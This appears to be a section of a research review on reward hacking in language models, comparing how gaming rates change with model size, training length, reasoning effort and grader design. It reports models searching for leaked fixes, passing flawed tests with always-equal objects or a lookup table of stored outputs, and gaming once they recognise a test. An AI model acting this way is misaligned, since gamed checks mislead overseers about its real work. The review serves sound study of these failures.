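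In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models look for such leftovers even when there are none. Eight models worked on 20 tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, with three runs per task. Gui had removed the later history and blocked the network, and the models could read files but not change them. Nearly every model looked for the answer at some point, whether by searching for later versions of the project, going through stored data that no longer belonged to any named version, or scanning the whole disk for another copy of the code.

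These searches were more common on tasks where a model's success varied from run to run. Gui treats those tasks as the hardest, although a task that every model always fails would show no variation. The pattern fits the arithmetic for GRPO, where shortcuts gain most on problems the model rarely solves honestly. Gui believes the models learned to search because earlier training environments had leaked answers. That is plausible, but the study only observed finished models, so it can't confirm the cause.

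Some flagged searches were also ordinary engineering. In a task about a program that failed to build, every model looked through the installed packages, and Gui accepts that this was probably part of the job. That search was the only one flagged for Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline.

In these cases, what the agent observes affects which exploits it can use. Copying a leftover fix requires only read access, while changing the tests also requires write access. The content of the data matters more than the amount, since one leftover file is enough to reveal the answer and many irrelevant files would only make it harder to find.

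### Model size: three different results

Yao and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, an image-and-language model, from 2 billion parameters (2B) to 32 billion (32B). A much larger model then judged 320 replies from each, counting a reply as gaming if, for example, it refused needlessly, ignored the question or relied on a stock phrase. The table gives the share of gaming replies under three rewards.

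| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Also compares words with a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Also checks for objects in the image by keyword | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Under the outcome-only reward, the rate of gaming fell by more than half as model size increased, with nearly all of the drop occurring by 8B. The judge also scored each reply from 0 to 10, alongside a reply from the same model before reinforcement learning. The 32B model, the largest, gamed the reward least often, but 54.9 per cent of its replies were worse after training, and its average score fell by 0.64. One likely reason is that the reward is higher for short replies, which can be poor without being refusals.

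The fall from 42.6 to 18.3 per cent may overstate how well larger models resist a bad reward. The judge's definition of gaming includes replies that are simply poor, and a small model may give a generic answer because it can't interpret the image. Yao and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the reward by examining only replies that earned more than the earlier model's reply to the same question. Gaming was more common among these than among all replies at both 2B and 32B, so higher rewards went disproportionately to gaming. They conclude that training creates new failures, but their measure doesn't show whether the earlier reply was already a failure.

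A harsher test gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and usually deducted 1 point for anything else, whatever the image showed. It covered 2B, 4B and 8B models, trained with three algorithms. The gaming rate stayed between 48 and 53 per cent under GRPO, and between 67 and 68 per cent under a related algorithm, RLOO. It clearly fell with model size only under DAPO, from 67.2 to 45.5 per cent. Greater skill with images helps little here, because answering well doesn't increase the reward.

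In June 2026, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* reported the opposite trend for code. Models were rewarded for the fraction of tests their programs passed in an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that compares as equal to whatever the test checks it against. A program counted as gaming if it scored at least 80 per cent on the flawed tests and under 10 per cent on a complete suite. After the same amount of training, the gaming rate rose with model size, from 8 per cent at 1.5B parameters to 48 per cent at 7B and 65 per cent at 14B.

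The paper describes this as a threshold, but three model sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steep, smooth rise. The 7B figure also appears to come from a model without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, whereas the 14B model had it. Instruction-tuned 7B Qwen gamed at a rate above 48 per cent, so part of the rise from 7B to 14B may not be due to size. The paper reports no rate for the 32B model included in its plan.

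A third result comes from the text gridworlds of Çağatan and Zhao, where model size made little difference. All four of their trained models, from 1.5B to 14B, learned to shuttle in the boat race. They also trained the models on a grid with a shortcut that costs points only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score counts the penalty either way. In the two 7B runs that learned the task, the visible score reached about 25 and the hidden score about 10. At 14B both scores were higher, at about 40 and 25, but the gap between them was still about 15 points. Çağatan and Zhao had to stop the 14B runs on this grid and the boat race before training had fully settled.

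These results are compatible if larger models are better at both doing the task and exploiting the grader. In Yao and colleagues' main experiment, refusing and giving empty replies are easy at any size, so a larger model mainly gains the ability to answer properly. Fooling a test suite takes some programming skill, which the 1.5B model may have lacked. Shuttling between two squares is easy for every model and earns as much reward as a lap. This explanation is a conjecture, and Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment doesn't fit it well, since only the larger networks learned to stop on the ramp even though stopping is easy.

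### Stronger products and larger programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared finished coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests combine those features in ways the specification requires. For a database program, the visible tests might check selecting, joining and grouping data separately, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The gaming score is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

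Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. Agents built on models that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, passed more of the hidden tests, so they had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden pass rates.

Most of that gap wasn't deliberate cheating. One agent wrote a database that passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its features worked separately but couldn't share information. A better programmer would have avoided this without being more honest, so the gap can shrink because a model is more competent. The result therefore doesn't show that stronger models are less willing to exploit a test.

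The gap also grew with the size of the program. Each tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution added about 27 percentage points to the gap at the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those above 25,000. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Larger programs have more connections between their parts, yet the longest tasks had an average of 54 visible tests, almost the same as the 53 for the shortest.

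### Training for longer, trying more often and thinking harder

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the rate of gaming rose by an average of 301 per cent in their coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. The larger rise in coding fits with the heavy use of coding graders in training, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had practised similar exploits or had just learned a style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find.

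Çağatan and Zhao's comparison was cleaner because they trained and tested the models on the same grids. Before training, there was no gap between visible and hidden scores like the one that appeared afterwards. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the bad policy on the supervisor grid but didn't prevent it.

Gaming can also start late, so checks that stop early can miss most of it. In the 14B run in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, the pass rate on the complete tests rose to 49 per cent near step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent, while the pass rate on the flawed tests reached 86 per cent. The rate of gaming did not stay above 25 per cent until about step 164, and it later approached 65 per cent.

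Earlier signs of gaming appeared in the model's answers to questions about fake solutions. At each stage of training, the researchers gave the model fixed examples of these solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it might get past the test. Some versions of the model gamed the test in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts but often gave good answers to all three questions. Twenty training steps later, their average gaming rate was 37 per cent.

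Correcting the reward reduced gaming but did not remove the model's ability to game the tests. At step 180 the researchers switched a copy of the model to the complete test suite, and gaming fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed tests, and gaming returned to 25 per cent in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs to study when gaming takes over. They defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts are gaming. Models that gamed more before training didn't necessarily reach this point sooner, and the onset varied even between runs with identical settings. Many experiments report a single run at each size, so their results should be read with some caution.

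Increasing the number of attempts per problem from 16 to as many as 64 could make exploitation start earlier. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of producing an exploit in each attempt, the chance of at least one is 15 per cent in 16 attempts and 47 per cent in 64.

Starting with the easiest problems, a common practice, led to gaming sooner than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems then come later, when the model has already found an exploit and few legitimate solutions compete with it.

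To predict the onset, they built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a gaming solution and any other result for each problem. It estimates how reinforcing one kind of result on one problem changes the probabilities for the other problems. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6B model and used it to predict the onset for a 4B model trained in eight different ways. The median prediction was off by 11.3 per cent on average. Using five real runs of the 4B model to predict five others gave an error of 23.5 per cent. Problem orders chosen with the simulator delayed the onset by 96.6 per cent on average compared with four standard orders, and honest accuracy before the onset was slightly higher.

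A program can also optimise against a grader without any training. Zhao and colleagues used a search program that repeatedly prompted a coding agent to write a C compiler and kept the version that passed the most visible tests. The agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line table that recognised the test programs and printed their stored outputs. The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search program selected it over the real compiler. Across all the tasks in the study, more search steps didn't reliably shrink the gap between visible and hidden pass rates, and in some settings they widened it.

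Giving a model more time to reason had a weaker effect on gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models. All six gamed more at high effort, though the margins of error overlapped for three of them. Each model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming, and two Claude models gamed at their highest rates, or tied for them, with no reasoning.

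In the boat race, by contrast, extra reasoning brought GPT-5-mini closer to the intended behaviour. Its hidden score rose from 12.7 at medium effort to 21.2 at high effort, still far below Qwen3-235B-Thinking's 48.4.

### Graders that check more

One remedy is to have the grader check more of what the designer values. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, this worked well at first. Their second reward gave up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer, so a reply had to contain something relevant to earn them. Gaming fell at every model size, and the average quality score was higher than before training. Even so, 26.4 per cent of the 32B model's replies got worse.

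Their third reward also checked whether the reply mentioned objects from the image. Another model had listed about 19 things visible in each picture. The reward increased when the reply named them and decreased when it used content words found in neither the list nor the reference answer. Naming five of 19 listed objects adds about 0.38 points and subtracts 0.05 for the extra length, whether or not the objects help to answer the question.

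The gaming rate was 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher with this check than without it. Each difference is only 7 to 11 replies out of 320, so none is convincing alone, but the rate was higher with the check in all four comparisons. Reading more of the image's content did not improve this reward, because a list of objects is a poor measure of whether the model understood the picture.

Yao and colleagues then replaced the keyword check with a large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, which judged whether the image supported the reply's claims. This lowered the gaming rate from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. They attribute the different outcome to the more reliable check, but this experiment also changed the task from dangerous requests to questions about charts. Qwen3-VL-235B judged the final results as well, so if it consistently misses certain errors, a model could learn to exploit them without raising the measured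 rate.

Better test suites also had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points for the database program but grew by 25 points for the C compiler. The added tests helped when the agent could connect the parts but had no incentive to, and were less useful when doing so was too difficult.

### What each form of scale did

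The table groups the results by what the researchers changed. "Gap" means the difference between the visible and hidden scores.

| What changed | Task | Effect on gaming | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size, 2B to 32B | Image questions, outcome-only reward | Fell from 42.6% to 18.3% | Yao and colleagues |
| Model size, 2B to 8B | Image questions, one rewarded sentence | Clear fall under one of three algorithms | Yao and colleagues |
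| Model size, 1.5B to 14B | Code with flawed tests | Rose from 8% to 65% | *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* |
| Model size, 1.5B to 14B | Boat race and supervisor grid | Gap persisted | Çağatan and Zhao |
| General ability of the product | Large programs | Gap shrank | Zhao and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning, before and after | Eight varied settings | Rose by 32% to 170% | Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues |
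| Reinforcement learning, before and after | Boat race and supervisor grid | Gap appeared | Çağatan and Zhao |
| Length of training | Code with flawed tests, 14B | Passed 25% at about step 164, then neared 65% | *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* |
| Attempts per problem, 16 to 64 | LeetCode problems | Could take over sooner | Deng and colleagues |
| Reasoning effort, low to high | Eight varied settings | Rose in all six models, clearly in three | Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues |
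| Reasoning effort, medium to high | Boat race, GPT-5-mini | Hidden score improved from 12.7 to 21.2 | Çağatan and Zhao |
| Program length, per tenfold increase | Large programs | 90th-percentile gap grew by 27 points | Zhao and colleagues |
| Reward inputs, with a keyword check | Image questions | Rose by 2.2 to 3.4 points | Yao and colleagues |
| Reward inputs, with a model's judgement | Chart questions | Fell from 10.0% to 8.5% | Yao and colleagues |

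None of these experiments changed the size of the observation while keeping the task, the model and the grader the same. Yao and colleagues didn't compare sharp images with blurred ones, for example, and Zhao and colleagues' longer programs were also harder to write. The experiments also didn't vary only the number of tools, which would test Wang and Huang's prediction.

### Gaming rates of released models

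METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. According to Gui, the cases it reported included models that found leaked solutions in a task's metadata or copied answers from the grader. The report dealt mainly with OpenAI's o3 and included realistic software tasks, so it showed that models still game graders after release.

In May 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared models on a broader range of tasks. Grok 4 gamed the tasks most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. Gui also cites a 2026 report from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, about a well-known set of repository tasks. One frontier model achieved most of its successes there by recovering the existing fix, and its score dropped substantially when Cursor blocked access to the project history and the web.

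Comparing two products, such as Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because different companies use their own training data, graders and methods for finding loopholes. One company may have trained its model against the exploits that a test contains. To isolate size, researchers would need to give models of several sizes the same data, reward and training, as Yao and colleagues tried to do with their four versions of Qwen3-VL. SpecBench has the same limitation as other product comparisons, and its agents also used different software to edit files and run commands. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the frontier model Claude Opus 4.6, still had gaps of about 43 to 48 points.

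A low rate may also mean that the model noticed the test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for signs of this and found very few, including one from Gemini 2.5 Pro in the email task. These remarks give only a lower limit on how often models noticed, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and companies often release only a summary of its reasoning or none at all. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress remarks about being tested. The model then took harmful actions more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it.

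Recognising that it is being tested can also lead a model to game the test. In one of Gui's runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the benchmark's builder might have left the fix in the project's history, so it searched the history. Without knowing how often a model recognised the tests, nobody can tell how closely its measured rate of gaming matches its behaviour in ordinary use.
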